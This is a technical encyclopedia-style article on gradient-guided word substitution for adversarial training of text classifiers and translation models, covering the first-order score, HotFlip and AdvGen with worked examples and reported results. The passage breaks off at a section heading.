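# Gradient-guided word substitution for training language models on hard examples

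## How a gradient picks a replacement word

Gradient-guided word substitution makes harder training sentences for a language model, a neural network that reads or produces text. The method replaces one or more words in a training sentence with words that raise the model's error, then trains the model on the altered sentence, usually with the original answer. It grew out of research on adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly to make a model fail. Unlike other methods that alter training text, it finds replacements with a single calculation that estimates how much each word in the vocabulary would raise the model's error in a given position.

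Gradient-guided word substitution is worth doing only if the altered sentence keeps its meaning, because otherwise the model learns a wrong answer. Words chosen by gradient must also help more than words picked at random or from a thesaurus, which take almost no computation to find.

### Tokens, embeddings, loss and gradients

Software first splits a text into tokens, the units that a model processes. Depending on the model, a token is a character, a word or a piece of a word. The model stores a table with one row for each possible token. This row is the token's embedding, a vector of often several hundred numbers that represents the token inside the network. Later layers compute with these vectors and have no access to the letters, so replacing a word means replacing its embedding in the network's input with another row from the table.

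Training adjusts a model to lower a number called the loss. For a model that sorts film reviews into positive and negative, the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct label. The loss is 0.105 when that probability is 0.9 and rises to 2.303 when it is 0.1. A model that predicts the next word has the same kind of loss, with the actual next word as the correct answer.

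A gradient is a vector of slopes. Ordinary training uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's weights, the adjustable numbers in its layers, and adjusts them to lower the loss. Word substitution uses the gradient with respect to the embedding at one position in the sentence. This gradient gives the rate at which the loss would change with each coordinate of that embedding if the weights stayed fixed. The same procedure computes both gradients. A forward pass runs the sentence through the network to produce the loss, and a backward pass applies the chain rule from the loss back towards the input.

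### Random swaps, synonyms, noise and gradient-guided swaps

Data augmentation means adding altered copies of training examples. Chen, Tam and colleagues (2021), in *An Empirical Survey of Data Augmentation for Limited Data Learning in NLP*, describe it as modifying existing data points with transformations based on prior knowledge of the problem. This knowledge is mostly the belief that the label will still be correct after the change.

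The crudest method swaps tokens at random. For models that predict the next token, *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) defines this as replacing a fixed fraction of the input tokens with tokens drawn uniformly from the vocabulary, while keeping the original sequence as the target. Synonym swaps are meant to preserve more of the meaning. They take the replacement from a dictionary of synonyms or from the word's neighbours in embedding space, though Chen and colleagues warn that such lists ignore context, which matters for words with several senses. A language model can instead propose words that fit the sentence. None of these methods uses the loss of the model being trained, so they produce easy and hard examples alike.

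Embedding noise uses the gradient to add a small vector to the words' embeddings, in the direction that increases the loss, but leaves the words themselves unchanged. The resulting embeddings generally lie between the rows of the embedding table and match no word. A gradient-guided swap uses the same gradient but has to produce a real token, so a person can read the altered sentence.

Training on examples altered to raise the current model's loss is adversarial training. Goyal, Doddapaneni and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP*, count both forms under that name: altered texts that join the training data, and perturbations inside the network that act as a regulariser, meaning a term in the loss that discourages fragile solutions. The standard statement of the goal comes from research on images, by Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards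 Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. With sentences in place of images it reads:

```
min over θ  of  E(x,y) [ max over x′ in S(x)  of  L(θ, x′, y) ]
```

Here θ stands for the weights, x for a sentence, y for its label, L for the loss and E for the average over the data. S(x) is the set of altered sentences that count as fair. The inner maximisation searches for the fair alteration with the highest loss, and the outer minimisation adjusts the weights to lower this worst-case loss. If the inner search were exact and the resulting loss were small for every sentence, no fair alteration of those sentences could make the model predict the wrong label.

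The inner search is enormous for text. A ten-word sentence in which each word has five permitted synonyms has 6¹⁰ versions, or about 60 million. The gradient replaces that search with an estimate, but the loss it reaches may fall short of the true maximum, in which case the guarantee no longer holds.

### Deriving the first-order score

Take one position in the sentence. Write e_old for the embedding of the word that stands there, e_new for the embedding of a possible replacement, and g for the gradient of the loss with respect to e_old. Call the jump between the two embeddings d = e_new − e_old. A Taylor expansion expresses the loss after the jump in terms of quantities measured before it:

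```
L(e_old + d) = L(e_old) + d·g + ½ d·Hd + ...
```

The dot in d·g is the dot product: multiply the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and add up. H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the loss curves. Dropping everything after d·g leaves the first-order score:

```
estimated rise in loss = (e_new − e_old)·g
```

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Training with Fast Gradient Projection Method*, justify dropping the rest by claiming that deep models are locally linear, meaning that the loss is close to a straight slope near a given input. They also interpret the score geometrically, as the length of the gradient times the distance the jump covers in the gradient's direction.

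Part of the literature writes the score in another form, which goes back to Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*. It starts from the one-hot vector of a token, a list as long as the vocabulary with a 1 in that token's place and 0 everywhere else. Looking up a row of the embedding table gives the same result as multiplying the one-hot vector by the table. The difference matters, as Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), in *ADAPT*, explain, because one cannot differentiate a lookup but can differentiate a multiplication. By the chain rule, the derivative of the loss with respect to the entry for any token v is the embedding of v times the gradient:

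```
∂L/∂x_v = e_v·g
```

A swap changes the old token's one-hot entry from 1 to 0 and the new token's entry from 0 to 1. Its estimated effect is the new token's derivative minus the old token's, e_new·g − e_old·g, which is the same first-order score as before. It is easier to see in the one-hot form than in the embedding form that tokens absent from the sentence also have derivatives, so every possible replacement has one.

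The gradient can be used to estimate how each possible word swap would change the loss without testing the swaps one by one. A backward pass gives the derivative of the loss with respect to every embedding in the sentence. In *Make Text Unlearnable*, Li, Liu and Gao (2023) multiply the matrix of these gradients by the embedding table, which scores every vocabulary word at every position. A sentence of 20 tokens and a vocabulary of 30,000 words allow about 600,000 single swaps. Measuring each one exactly would take about 600,000 forward passes, while the estimate takes one forward pass, one backward pass and the multiplication.

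The expansion also saves computation outside adversarial work. *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (2026) applies it to a reward model, a network that grades another model's answers, to find out which tokens contributed to the grade. The gradient takes a single backward pass for the whole answer, whereas direct substitution takes one forward pass for each token.

### A worked example

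Suppose a classifier reads the review "a good film", whose label is positive, and gives that label a probability of 0.9, so the loss is 0.105. The numbers in this example are invented, and embeddings have only two coordinates to keep the arithmetic simple. "Good" has the embedding (1.0, 0.5), and the gradient at its position is (−0.8, 0.3). The gradient's first coordinate is negative, so the loss rises when the embedding's first coordinate falls.

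| Candidate | Embedding | Jump from "good" | Dot product with gradient | Cosine with gradient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| fine | (0.7, 0.6) | (−0.3, 0.1) | 0.27 | 0.999 |
| decent | (0.6, 0.4) | (−0.4, −0.1) | 0.29 | 0.823 |
| great | (1.2, 0.4) | (0.2, −0.1) | −0.19 | −0.995 |
| bad | (−0.9, 0.2) | (−1.9, −0.3) | 1.43 | 0.870 |

For "decent", the sum is (−0.4)(−0.8) + (−0.1)(0.3) = 0.32 − 0.03 = 0.29. The one-hot calculation gives the same result, since subtracting the derivative for "good" from the derivative for "decent" gives −0.36 − (−0.65) = 0.29.

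With no restriction, "bad" scores highest by a wide margin. The substitution does raise the loss, since a competent classifier should give "a bad film" a low probability of being positive. But the copy is a harmful training example because it keeps its old label, which would teach the model that "a bad film" is a positive review. Ebrahimi and colleagues use the same pair of words to explain why swapping whole words needs constraints on meaning. Other words cause the same problem. In a model that works, the words that most affect the loss are often the ones that determine the right answer, so an unrestricted search will tend to find them.

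The usual protection is a candidate set, a list of permitted replacements drawn up before the gradient is used. It may contain synonyms, or the words that a language model rates as most likely in that position. Suppose the set contains "fine", "decent" and "great". The dot product then selects "decent". "Great" would lower the loss, making the example easier.

Some systems rank the candidates by cosine similarity instead. Cheng, Jiang and Macherey (2019), in *Robust Neural Machine Translation with Doubly Adversarial Inputs*, choose the word whose jump makes the smallest angle with the gradient. Cosine similarity is the dot product divided by the lengths of both vectors, so it measures direction and ignores distance. By this measure "fine" ranks above "decent", with 0.999 against 0.823, because the jump to "fine" runs almost exactly along the gradient. "Decent" has the higher dot product because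 the jump to it is longer.

Unlike cosine similarity, the dot product estimates the rise in loss. Cosine similarity doesn't score a word higher merely because it is far away, but it also doesn't ensure that a replacement preserves meaning. In this example it ranks "fine" above "bad", but a word at (−1.4, 1.4), which is further from "good" than "bad" is, would lie exactly along the gradient and get the maximum score of 1.0. Cheng and colleagues rely on a small set of candidates from a language model to keep the replacements sensible.

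The same example can illustrate embedding noise. A step of length 0.3 from "good" along the gradient ends at about (0.72, 0.61), which is very close to "fine" but matches no word in the table.

### Where the estimate fails

One entry in the table predicts an impossible loss. The loss on "a good film" is 0.105, and the score predicts that replacing "good" with "great" would lower it by 0.19, making it negative. The loss is the negative logarithm of a probability, so it can't fall below zero. The slope at "good" is correct, but the score extends it in a straight line, while the actual loss flattens out as it nears zero.

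The same curvature distorts the other scores. Suppose the classifier is a logistic regression, the simplest model that fits the numbers, and the rest of the sentence stays fixed. The true rise in loss is then 1.00 for "decent", compared with an estimate of 0.29, and about 12 for "bad", compared with an estimate of 1.43. The estimates are too low because the model was confident about the original sentence, which put it on the flat part of the loss curve, and every harmful substitution moves it to a steeper part. The candidates are still ranked correctly because the loss depends only on the total score for "positive", which is linear in the embedding. In a deep network that score is not linear in the embedding, so the ranking can be wrong too.

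The approximation gets worse with longer jumps because the first neglected term in the expansion grows with the square of the jump's length. The jump to "bad" is about six times as long as the jump to "fine", so for equal curvature the neglected term is 37 times as large. Mądry and colleagues saw the effect of distance even in images, where changes can be arbitrarily small. The link between harmful perturbations and the gradient's direction weakened as the perturbations grew, and some harmful perturbations even pointed against the gradient. In text, a change can be no smaller than the distance to the nearest permitted word.

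Li and colleagues compared estimated and actual changes in loss on a small recurrent network that classifies film reviews. They wanted swaps that lower the loss, so that a model trained on the text without permission would learn nothing from it, but the approximation is the same with the opposite sign. The estimates generally had the right sign but were far off in size. On an untrained network, the loss fell by 0.0098 against an estimate of 0.0004. On a trained one, it fell by 0.3675 against an estimate of 0.0012, and in another case by 0.4191 against 0.0379. Curvature may not be the only cause, because their formula, as printed, multiplies the gradient by the new embedding without subtracting the old one. At a single position, this shifts all scores equally and leaves the ranking unchanged, but it affects the size of the estimates and any comparison between positions.

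The gradient's ranking of swaps can also be unreliable, which matters more than an error in the predicted size of their effects. Cardoso and colleagues tested the ranking on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, while searching for prompts that strongly activate a chosen internal feature of the model. For each of 50 features, they drew swaps from the 1,024 tokens that the gradient rated best and checked which ones helped. Within this group, a better rank barely improved a swap's odds of success, though the largest gains did cluster near the top. They also found many improvements that the gradient had rated poorly among swaps proposed by the model's own word predictions. A feature that responds to one particular token can change unusually abruptly when a word is swapped, and a classifier's loss may well change more smoothly. Still, the experiment gives good reason to treat the gradient's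 score as a noisy hint about which swaps have large effects.

Adding up the scores of several swaps can be misleading, because each score is calculated as if the rest of the sentence stayed the same. In "a truly good film", replacing "truly" with "hardly" makes the review negative, and so does replacing "good" with "bad". Making both swaps gives "a hardly bad film", which is mild praise. Two swaps that each raise the loss on their own can therefore cancel out when combined. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2021) gives the double negative as an example of a combined effect that a greedy search, which settles one swap at a time, cannot identify.

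Recomputing the gradient after every swap helps somewhat. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026), which alters a model's written reasoning so that a rival system learns less from copying it, takes this approach. It picks the position and token with the highest score, makes that swap, and repeats. The new gradients can reflect the swaps already made, but they don't identify swaps that look weak now and would become strong in combination with later ones. Each round also requires another backward pass.

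### Shortlist by gradient, then measure

The common remedy for a noisy estimate is to use it only to shortlist candidates. Wallace, Stern and Song (2020), in *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems*, call the first-order approximation imperfect, so they run the model with each of the 50 best-scoring tokens and keep the one with the best measured result. Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Perturbations Propagate*, do the same with GPT-2 and Qwen2.5, two families of open language models. For each position, they shortlist the 50 tokens with the largest estimated rise in loss, measure the actual loss for each, and make a swap only if it raises the loss.

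The check takes 50 forward passes per position, compared with the tens of thousands needed to test the whole vocabulary. A longer shortlist finds stronger swaps, but with diminishing returns. Measuring the true loss eliminates tokens that scored too high, but it cannot recover damaging tokens that scored too low to reach the shortlist. The findings of Cardoso and colleagues suggest that such tokens can be common.

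When there are few candidates, a forward pass can check each one. In the worked example, three forward passes would be enough to choose between "fine", "decent" and "great" without a gradient. The gradient is more useful when there are many candidates, the sentence is long, or the procedure has to run on every batch of a long training run.

### The training loop

During training the altered sentence normally joins the original one and does not replace it. Wang and colleagues start from an objective that earlier work on images had introduced:

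```
α · L(θ, x, y) + (1 − α) · L(θ, x′, y)
```

The weight α, which Cheng and colleagues set to 0.5, divides the training effort between the clean sentence x and its altered copy x′. They also argue that training needs many altered copies, all generated using the current model. Hard sentences generated once against a finished model become outdated as soon as retraining changes its weights. Speed matters most here because the weights change at every step, and a slow search cannot keep up. They report that generating their examples added at most 20% to the training time of a standard translation model.

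Individual systems skip or merge some of the steps, but the general procedure runs as follows.

1. Take a batch of training sentences with their labels. Run a forward pass to get the loss and a backward pass to get the gradient at every embedding. Leave the weights unchanged for now.
2. Choose the positions to alter, either at random or by looking for the highest scores in the sentence.
3. Draw up the candidate set for each chosen position, and remove the original word from it.
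4. Score each candidate by (e_new − e_old)·g, or by the cosine between the two vectors. Keep the best one, or a shortlist of the best.
5. If there is a shortlist, run the model on each altered sentence and keep the word with the highest measured loss. If no word raises the loss, keep the original.
6. To change further words with up-to-date scores, compute new gradients on the altered sentence and return to step 2. To save time, make all the swaps at once from the first set of gradients.
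7. Attach the original label to the altered sentence and compute the combined loss on the clean and altered versions. Treat the chosen words as fixed input, so that no gradient flows back through the choice itself.
8. Update the weights to lower the combined loss. Then take the next batch and search for new swaps against the updated model.

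## HotFlip: flipping characters in a news classifier

Ebrahimi and colleagues published HotFlip at the 2018 conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics. It combined two ideas that had appeared separately in 2016. One group had used gradients to pick replacement words, but only to fool a model. Another had trained a model on gradient-chosen changes that didn't correspond to real words.

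### The forerunners of 2016

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks*, attacked a network that classified film reviews as positive or negative. For each word they tried to change, they computed how the network's output for the review's current label would change with each of the 128 coordinates of the word's embedding, and kept only the signs. They then searched a dictionary of 10,000 words for the replacement whose embedding differed from the original's in the directions that best matched the signs that would lower that output. They repeated this for other words until the prediction changed.

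Matching signs is cruder than the first-order score because it ignores the size of the slope and of the difference between embeddings in each coordinate. It still made the network misclassify all 2,000 training reviews, with averages of about 9 changes and 71 words per review. In the negative review "I wouldn't rent this one even on dollar rental night", it replaced "I" with "Excellent". The result is ungrammatical, but a reader can still tell that the reviewer disliked the film. Papernot and colleagues left grammar and meaning to future work and did not train on the altered reviews.

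Embedding noise for text comes from Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*. They joined all the embeddings of a text into one long vector and added this noise to it:

```
r = ε · g / ‖g‖
```

Here g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the joined vector, ‖g‖ is its length, and ε sets the size of the step. The training objective adds the loss on the noisy embeddings to the ordinary loss. The model could make the noise negligible by learning very large embeddings, so the method rescales the embeddings to a fixed variance.

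On IMDB, a standard collection of film reviews, the noise cut the error on unaltered test reviews from 7.39% to 6.21%, while random noise only cut it to 7.20%. Miyato and colleagues explain that a random vector in a high-dimensional space is almost perpendicular to the gradient, so it hardly raises the loss. The training also rearranged the embeddings. "Bad" had been the third-nearest neighbour of "good", presumably because the two words fit the same grammatical slots, but it fell to nineteenth place. Choosing replacement words from a model's nearest neighbours is therefore risky, because a near neighbour can have the opposite meaning.

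They proposed the embedding noise only to help classifiers generalise better. They saw little sense in using it as a defence, since an attacker types words and normally cannot access the embeddings.

### Edits as vectors

The classifier in HotFlip's main experiments takes characters as input, so each letter, digit and punctuation mark has its own one-hot vector. Ebrahimi and colleagues represent a flip, which changes one character into another, as a vector with −1 in the old character's place, +1 in the new character's place and 0 everywhere else. The dot product of this vector with the gradient is the first-order score. Researchers later used the same construction to train search and reward models.

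Insertions and deletions are chains of flips, because they shift the rest of the word by one place. Suppose the word "cat" has a blank after it as padding:

```
position     1  2  3  4
before       c  a  t  _
after        c  a  r  t
```

Inserting an "r" to turn "cat" into "cart" takes two flips, "t" to "r" in the third position and blank to "t" in the fourth. Deleting the "r" reverses both. The score of an insertion is based on the sum of its flips' scores. Because the sum alone would favour edits that move many letters, HotFlip divides it by the length of the edit vector, which is √(2N) for N flips. The divisor is 2 for "cart" and √2 for a single flip.

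The score for an insertion near the start of a long word is the sum of many separate estimates, so it is probably less reliable than the score for a flip. When HotFlip could use all three types of edit, about 80% of its edits were flips, and deletions outnumbered insertions by two to one.

To preserve meaning, HotFlip allows an edit only if the resulting string is not already a word in the vocabulary, so "mood" can become "mooP" but not "moon". In an article about the hundredth birthday of the South African township of Soweto, the change to "mooP" switched the classifier's answer from world news with 57% confidence to science and technology with 95%.

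### Searching for several edits

HotFlip uses beam search to find edits that work well together. At each step it computes fresh gradients for each of the partly altered texts it has kept, scores every possible next edit, and keeps the sequences of edits with the highest total scores. The number kept is the beam width. With a width of one, this is a greedy search.

For a beam width b and a budget of r edits, the search takes O(br) forward passes and as many backward passes. An exact search would measure the loss for every possible edit at every step, which takes O(brL|V|) forward passes for a text of L characters and an alphabet of |V| characters. Ebrahimi and colleagues used a beam width of 10 and let the attack change up to 10% of the characters. With these settings, a hypothetical text of 200 characters and an alphabet of 70 would require about 200 forward and 200 backward passes, compared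 with 2.8 million forward passes for the exact search.

The beam search succeeded against an undefended classifier for more than 90% of articles, even when success required 90% confidence in the wrong topic. When 50% confidence was enough, the search changed only 4.18% of the characters on average.

### Training on flipped articles

The training experiment used AG's News, which has 120,000 training articles and 7,600 test articles in four topics: world, sports, business, and science and technology. For each training article, Ebrahimi and colleagues flipped 20% of the characters, a share they tuned on held-out articles. A beam search for every article would have been too slow, so they ran one backward pass and made all the highest-scoring flips at once. They also left out insertions and deletions, which take many times longer to generate.

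They compared this with three alternatives: no defence, embedding noise adapted to characters, and random changes to any character in the alphabet. At test time, they attacked the classifier using flips and beam search, and counted any wrong topic as a success.

| Training | Error on clean articles | Attack success rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No defence | 8.27% | 98.16% |
| Embedding noise | 8.03% | 87.43% |
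| Random character changes | 8.60% | 95.63% |
| Gradient-chosen flips | 7.65% | 69.32% |

Training on random changes lowered the attack success rate by less than 3 points, while training on gradient-chosen flips lowered it by almost 29. Both kinds of training include misspelled words, so exposure to misspellings alone can't explain most of the gain. The comparison with embedding noise is less fair, because gradient-flip training uses the same kind of edit as the test attack, ranked by the same score, while noise training includes no flipped letters.

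The improvement on clean articles is less certain. It amounts to about 47 fewer mistakes in 7,600 test articles, and the standard error of each error rate is about 0.3 points. A true gain of 0.6 points is plausible, but so is a much smaller one. The slightly higher error with random changes could easily be due to chance.

### Why the attack still succeeds

An attacker could fool the classifier on 69% of articles, a rate Ebrahimi and colleagues call unacceptable. They attribute it mainly to the difference between the searches used in training and in the test. In training, the flips were made all at once using gradients from the unaltered article, so several could damage the same word when one would have been enough. The beam search used in the test updates its gradients after every flip and can build on earlier damage, which makes it a stronger attack than the one used in training. Image researchers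 had met the same problem, since their strongest attacks were too slow to use in training.

In *White-to-Black*, Gil, Chai and colleagues (2019) used HotFlip on a classifier of toxic comments and counted how many flips different search methods needed to change the classifier's answer. A beam search of width 10 needed 4.5 flips on average, a greedy search 13.8, and random flipping 56. Most of the gap between beam and greedy search came from the about 15% of comments that repeat profanities many times. On the rest, a greedy search that recomputes its gradient after each flip did almost as well as the beam, with 2.24 flips against 2.16, while random flipping needed about 25.

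Training protects a model much better when the test attack is no stronger than the training attack. In *On Adversarial Examples for Character-Level Neural Machine Translation*, Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou (2018) trained translation models with one edit to every word, choosing all the edits from a single backward pass, and attacked them in the same way. The edits included flips, insertions, deletions and swaps of neighbouring letters. The gradient predicted the damage fairly well. Across German test sentences, the rank correlation between estimated and true increases in loss was 0.61, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The French-to-English results below are BLEU scores, which measure overlap with a human translation, and higher is better.

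| Training | Clean text | Natural misspellings | Random edits | Gradient-chosen edits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No altered text | 37.54 | 19.17 | 6.85 | 5.36 |
| Random edits | 34.48 | 21.59 | 32.62 | 13.60 |
| Gradient-chosen edits | 37.15 | 23.65 | 32.72 | 31.94 |

Training on gradient-chosen edits protected the model against random edits as well as training on random edits did, and it reduced quality on clean text far less. The model trained on random edits still collapsed under gradient-chosen ones. German and Czech showed the same pattern. But on a more extreme form of random noise, the gradient-trained French model scored only 7.78. Training took three times as long as usual, which seems reasonable for this result.

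Neither experiment guarantees robustness to untested attacks. In *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025) computed such guarantees for classifiers on AG's News, covering every possible character insertion, deletion or replacement. They certified a correct answer for 38.80% of articles after any single edit and for 13.93% after any two. By comparison, HotFlip's attack could change up to 10% of the characters.

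### Whether people can still read the articles

To check that the flips preserve meaning, Ebrahimi and colleagues took 600 articles that the classifier had labelled correctly and altered half of them until the classifier mislabelled them. At least three crowd workers labelled each article. Their median accuracy was 87.49% on the clean articles and 85.71% on the altered ones, a drop of 1.78 points.

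Other studies also found that character edits had little effect on how people judged a text. Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019), in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, found that 48 of 50 successfully attacked film reviews kept their sentiment, compared with 49 of 50 unaltered ones. In Gil and colleagues' experiment, annotators considered 87.6% of the attacked toxic comments toxic, compared with 89.8% of the originals.

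All three checks used texts from an attack, which stops as soon as the model misclassifies the text. The training copies in HotFlip were much more heavily damaged, with one character in five flipped. No crowd workers read these copies, and some were probably hard to read. But the label is only one of four broad topics, which a reader can often guess from a few intact words, and the lower error on clean text suggests that wrong labels were not a serious problem.

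### The word-level trial

Ebrahimi and colleagues also tried HotFlip on a classifier that reads whole words and judges the sentiment of film reviews. They allowed a swap only if the cosine similarity between the two words' embeddings exceeded 0.8 and both words were the same part of speech. The attack could not replace function words such as "the", or swap one form of a word for another.

With one or two swaps per review, attacks met these conditions and fooled the classifier on only 41 test sentences, 2% of those it had classified correctly. In two of the published examples, the attack made a positive word in a hostile review more positive, replacing "good" with "terrific" and "nice" with "wonderful". Such swaps don't mislead a reader, who sees that the rest of the review is scathing. Ebrahimi and colleagues concluded that so few examples posed little threat to word-level models, and they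 did not train on them.

The similarity threshold alone may have ruled out most swaps. In the film-review model that Miyato and colleagues trained without noise, the nearest neighbour of "great" had a cosine similarity of only about 0.76, so a threshold of 0.8 would have left no replacement. Embeddings differ between models, but this example shows that a rule that excludes "bad" can easily exclude suitable replacements too.

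Characters were easier to flip than words for two reasons. Readers can work out a misspelled word from its other letters and the context, so almost any flip is permissible, and an article has thousands of possible flips. When a whole word is replaced, the new word has its own meaning, so readers see no misspelling to correct.

The other reason is how the models represent misspelled words. A word-level model replaces any string it doesn't know with a single "unknown" token, so most misspellings of a word have the same effect. A character-level model computes a separate representation for every string, and a small edit can change that representation a lot. Ebrahimi and colleagues found that changing one character turned "local" into "loral", whose nearest neighbours in the classifier were "moral" and "coral". Pruthi and colleagues compared the two kinds of model on film reviews, trying every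 permitted edit until one caused an error. A single edit cut the accuracy of a word-level model from 79.2% to 58.6%, and that of a character-level model from 70.3% to 32.6%.

### Models that read pieces of words

HotFlip's character flips don't transfer to most later language models, which read pieces of words. Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* that the method needs a gradient for each character, which only a character-level model provides. In a word-piece model, changing one letter can change how the whole word is split. *When Is Noise Response Universal?* (2026) reports that this disrupts the token sequence 4 to 10 times as much as deleting a word.

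Character-level training can still work on word-piece models if something other than the gradient chooses the edits. Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained Google's BERT, one such model, on edits chosen by running the model on many candidates. This cut the success rate of one-character attacks from 64.02% to 20.34%, but clean accuracy on film reviews fell from 92.43% to 87.20%. The training did not protect against word swaps, which succeeded about 95% of the time before and after.

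## AdvGen: replacing words on both sides of a translation model

HotFlip's rules for whole words excluded almost every swap. In 2019, Cheng and colleagues at Google tried a looser rule in a method called AdvGen, which uses a language model to find words that fit the sentence and the gradient to choose one of them. They used it to train translation models, which take both a source sentence and its translation as input during training, and AdvGen replaces words in both.

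### How a translation model learns

A translation model trains on pairs of sentences, each made up of a source sentence and a human translation. One part of the network, the encoder, turns the source sentence x into a series of vectors. The other part, the decoder, predicts the translation y one token at a time, using these vectors and the tokens that come earlier in the translation. The loss adds up the negative log probabilities of the correct tokens:

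```
L = − Σ_j log P(y_j | y_1, ..., y_(j−1), x)
```

In training, the earlier tokens come from the human translation, so the decoder's input is that translation shifted by one place, with a start symbol in front. After training, the model has no human translation and continues from its own previous words, including any wrong ones, a situation that ordinary training doesn't include. *Rethinking Perturbations in Encoder-Decoders for Fast Training* (Takase and Kiyono, 2021) discusses a 2015 remedy called scheduled sampling, which feeds the decoder some of its own predicted words during training.

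### Swaps in the source sentence

AdvGen randomly picks a fixed share of the positions in the source sentence, 25% in the Chinese-English experiments. For each position, it uses a bidirectional language model, which reads the words on both sides, to find the ten most likely words in the vocabulary, and removes the original word if it is among them. It then chooses the candidate whose change in embedding from the original word has the highest cosine similarity with the gradient of the translation loss. It makes all the swaps at once and keeps the human translation as the correct answer.

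The language model narrows the possible replacements from about 46,000 Chinese tokens to ten, but words that fit the same gap can mean different things. In their opening example, Cheng and colleagues replace "he" with "she" in a Chinese sentence about a disabled person and call the change minor. But a model trained on the altered sentence with its old translation would learn to translate "she" as "he".

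### Swaps in the decoder's input

AdvGen then runs a second time, on the decoder's input. Suppose the source sentence means "the plane landed safely". In this invented example, AdvGen replaces "plane" with "aircraft":

```
position           1        2         3         4
usual input        START    the       plane     landed
altered input      START    the       aircraft  landed
correct output     the      plane     landed    safely
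```

The decoder still has to predict "plane" in the second position, and "landed" in the third after reading "aircraft". Cheng and colleagues call this a defence. Swaps in the source sentence cause mistakes in the translation, and training on altered decoder input teaches the decoder to continue correctly after them.

The second run takes its gradient from the loss on the altered source sentence x′. The candidates come from an equal mix of two predictions, one from a language model for the target language and one from the translation model itself. To choose positions, AdvGen uses the model's attention weights, which measure how strongly each target position draws on each source word. If M_ij is the weight between source word i and target position j, the probability of choosing position j is:

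```
P(j) = Σ_i M_ij / Σ_k Σ_i M_ik      (i runs over the swapped source words only)
```

Suppose AdvGen has swapped one source word, and that word's weights for four target positions are 0.1, 0.6, 0.1 and 0. The probabilities of choosing those positions for a swap are then 12.5%, 75%, 12.5% and 0. AdvGen therefore tends to swap words in the part of the translation that the altered source word affects. In the Chinese-English experiments, it changed half of the decoder's input.

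### The four-part loss

With z for the decoder's usual input and z′ for the altered one, the training objective adds four losses with equal weight:

```
total = L(x, z → y) + L(x′, z′ → y) + LM_source + LM_target
```

The first term is the ordinary translation loss, and the second is the loss on the sentence pair with words replaced on both sides. The last two train the language models that propose candidates. Cheng and colleagues pretrained these models on the source and target sides of the same translation data, without extra text, and kept updating them afterwards. Each language model shares its embedding table with the translation model, so these two losses also change how the translation model represents words. The translation model can therefore benefit from the language-model losses without training on any swapped words, which matters when interpreting the results.

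### The results in 2019

The main experiment used 1.2 million Chinese-English sentence pairs and a Transformer, the network design that most later language models use. Cheng and colleagues built the comparison methods below on the same network.

| Training | BLEU on the validation set |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 44.59 |
| Word dropout (sets random word embeddings to zero) | 44.96 |
| Embedding noise | 45.11 |
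| SwitchOut (random replacement) | 45.47 |
| Stability training with word-level noise | 45.78 |
| AdvGen | 46.95 |

AdvGen's settings were tuned on this validation set, which could have inflated its score, but its gains over ordinary training were similar on five separate test sets, between 1.79 and 2.80 points. AdvGen also beat back-translation, the standard technique of machine-translating extra English text into Chinese to make more training pairs. Back-translation scored 46.39 with 1.2 million extra sentences, and the two methods together scored 47.74.

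On English-German translation, with 4.5 million sentence pairs, AdvGen raised the score from 27.30 to 28.34 for a standard-sized Transformer and from 28.40 to 30.01 for a larger one. These gains were large for the time, and the models were trained from scratch on a single language pair.

### Where the gain comes from

Cheng and colleagues also trained Chinese-English models with parts of the method removed.

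| Language-model losses | Source swaps | Decoder-input swaps | BLEU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| no | no | no | 44.59 |
| yes | no | no | 45.08 |
| yes | yes | no | 45.23 |
| yes | no | yes | 46.26 |
| no | yes | yes | 46.61 |
| yes | yes | yes | 46.95 |

The language-model losses alone add 0.49 points, so 45.08 is the fair baseline for judging the swaps. Swapping only source words adds 0.15 to that, a difference that retraining with another random seed could easily produce. Swapping only words in the decoder's input adds 1.18. Combining source swaps with decoder swaps seems to add a further 0.69 points, but part of this gain may come from how the decoder positions were chosen. The attention formula for choosing them depends on the source swaps, so Cheng and colleagues chose them at random in the run without source swaps.

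Heavier swapping makes the contrast between the two sides sharper:

| Share of source words replaced | No decoder words replaced | 25% | 50% | 75% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 44.59 | 46.19 | 46.26 | 46.14 |
| 25% | 45.23 | 46.72 | 46.95 | 46.52 |
| 50% | 44.25 | 45.34 | 45.39 | 45.94 |
| 75% | 44.18 | 44.98 | 45.35 | 45.37 |

If the decoder's input is left intact, training with half or more of the source words replaced produces a worse model than training with no replacements. Replacing three-quarters of the decoder's input words makes the model barely worse than replacing a quarter of them.

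A likely reason is that the model can find out what to translate only from the source sentence. If "Monday" becomes "Tuesday" there, the old translation is wrong, and the model learns an error. But if the same swap happens in the decoder's input, the source still reads "Monday" and the correct translation doesn't change. The decoder then has to rely more on the source and less on the preceding words, which is useful practice for when those words are its own output. Most of AdvGen's gain thus seems to come from changing the decoder's input, where a change of meaning does little harm.

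None of these runs shows how much the gradient contributes, since training on imperfect input could help the decoder even if the replacement words were chosen without a gradient. Testing this would require a model trained with words drawn at random from the same ten candidates, at the same positions and with the same losses.

### Why the SwitchOut comparison doesn't isolate the gradient

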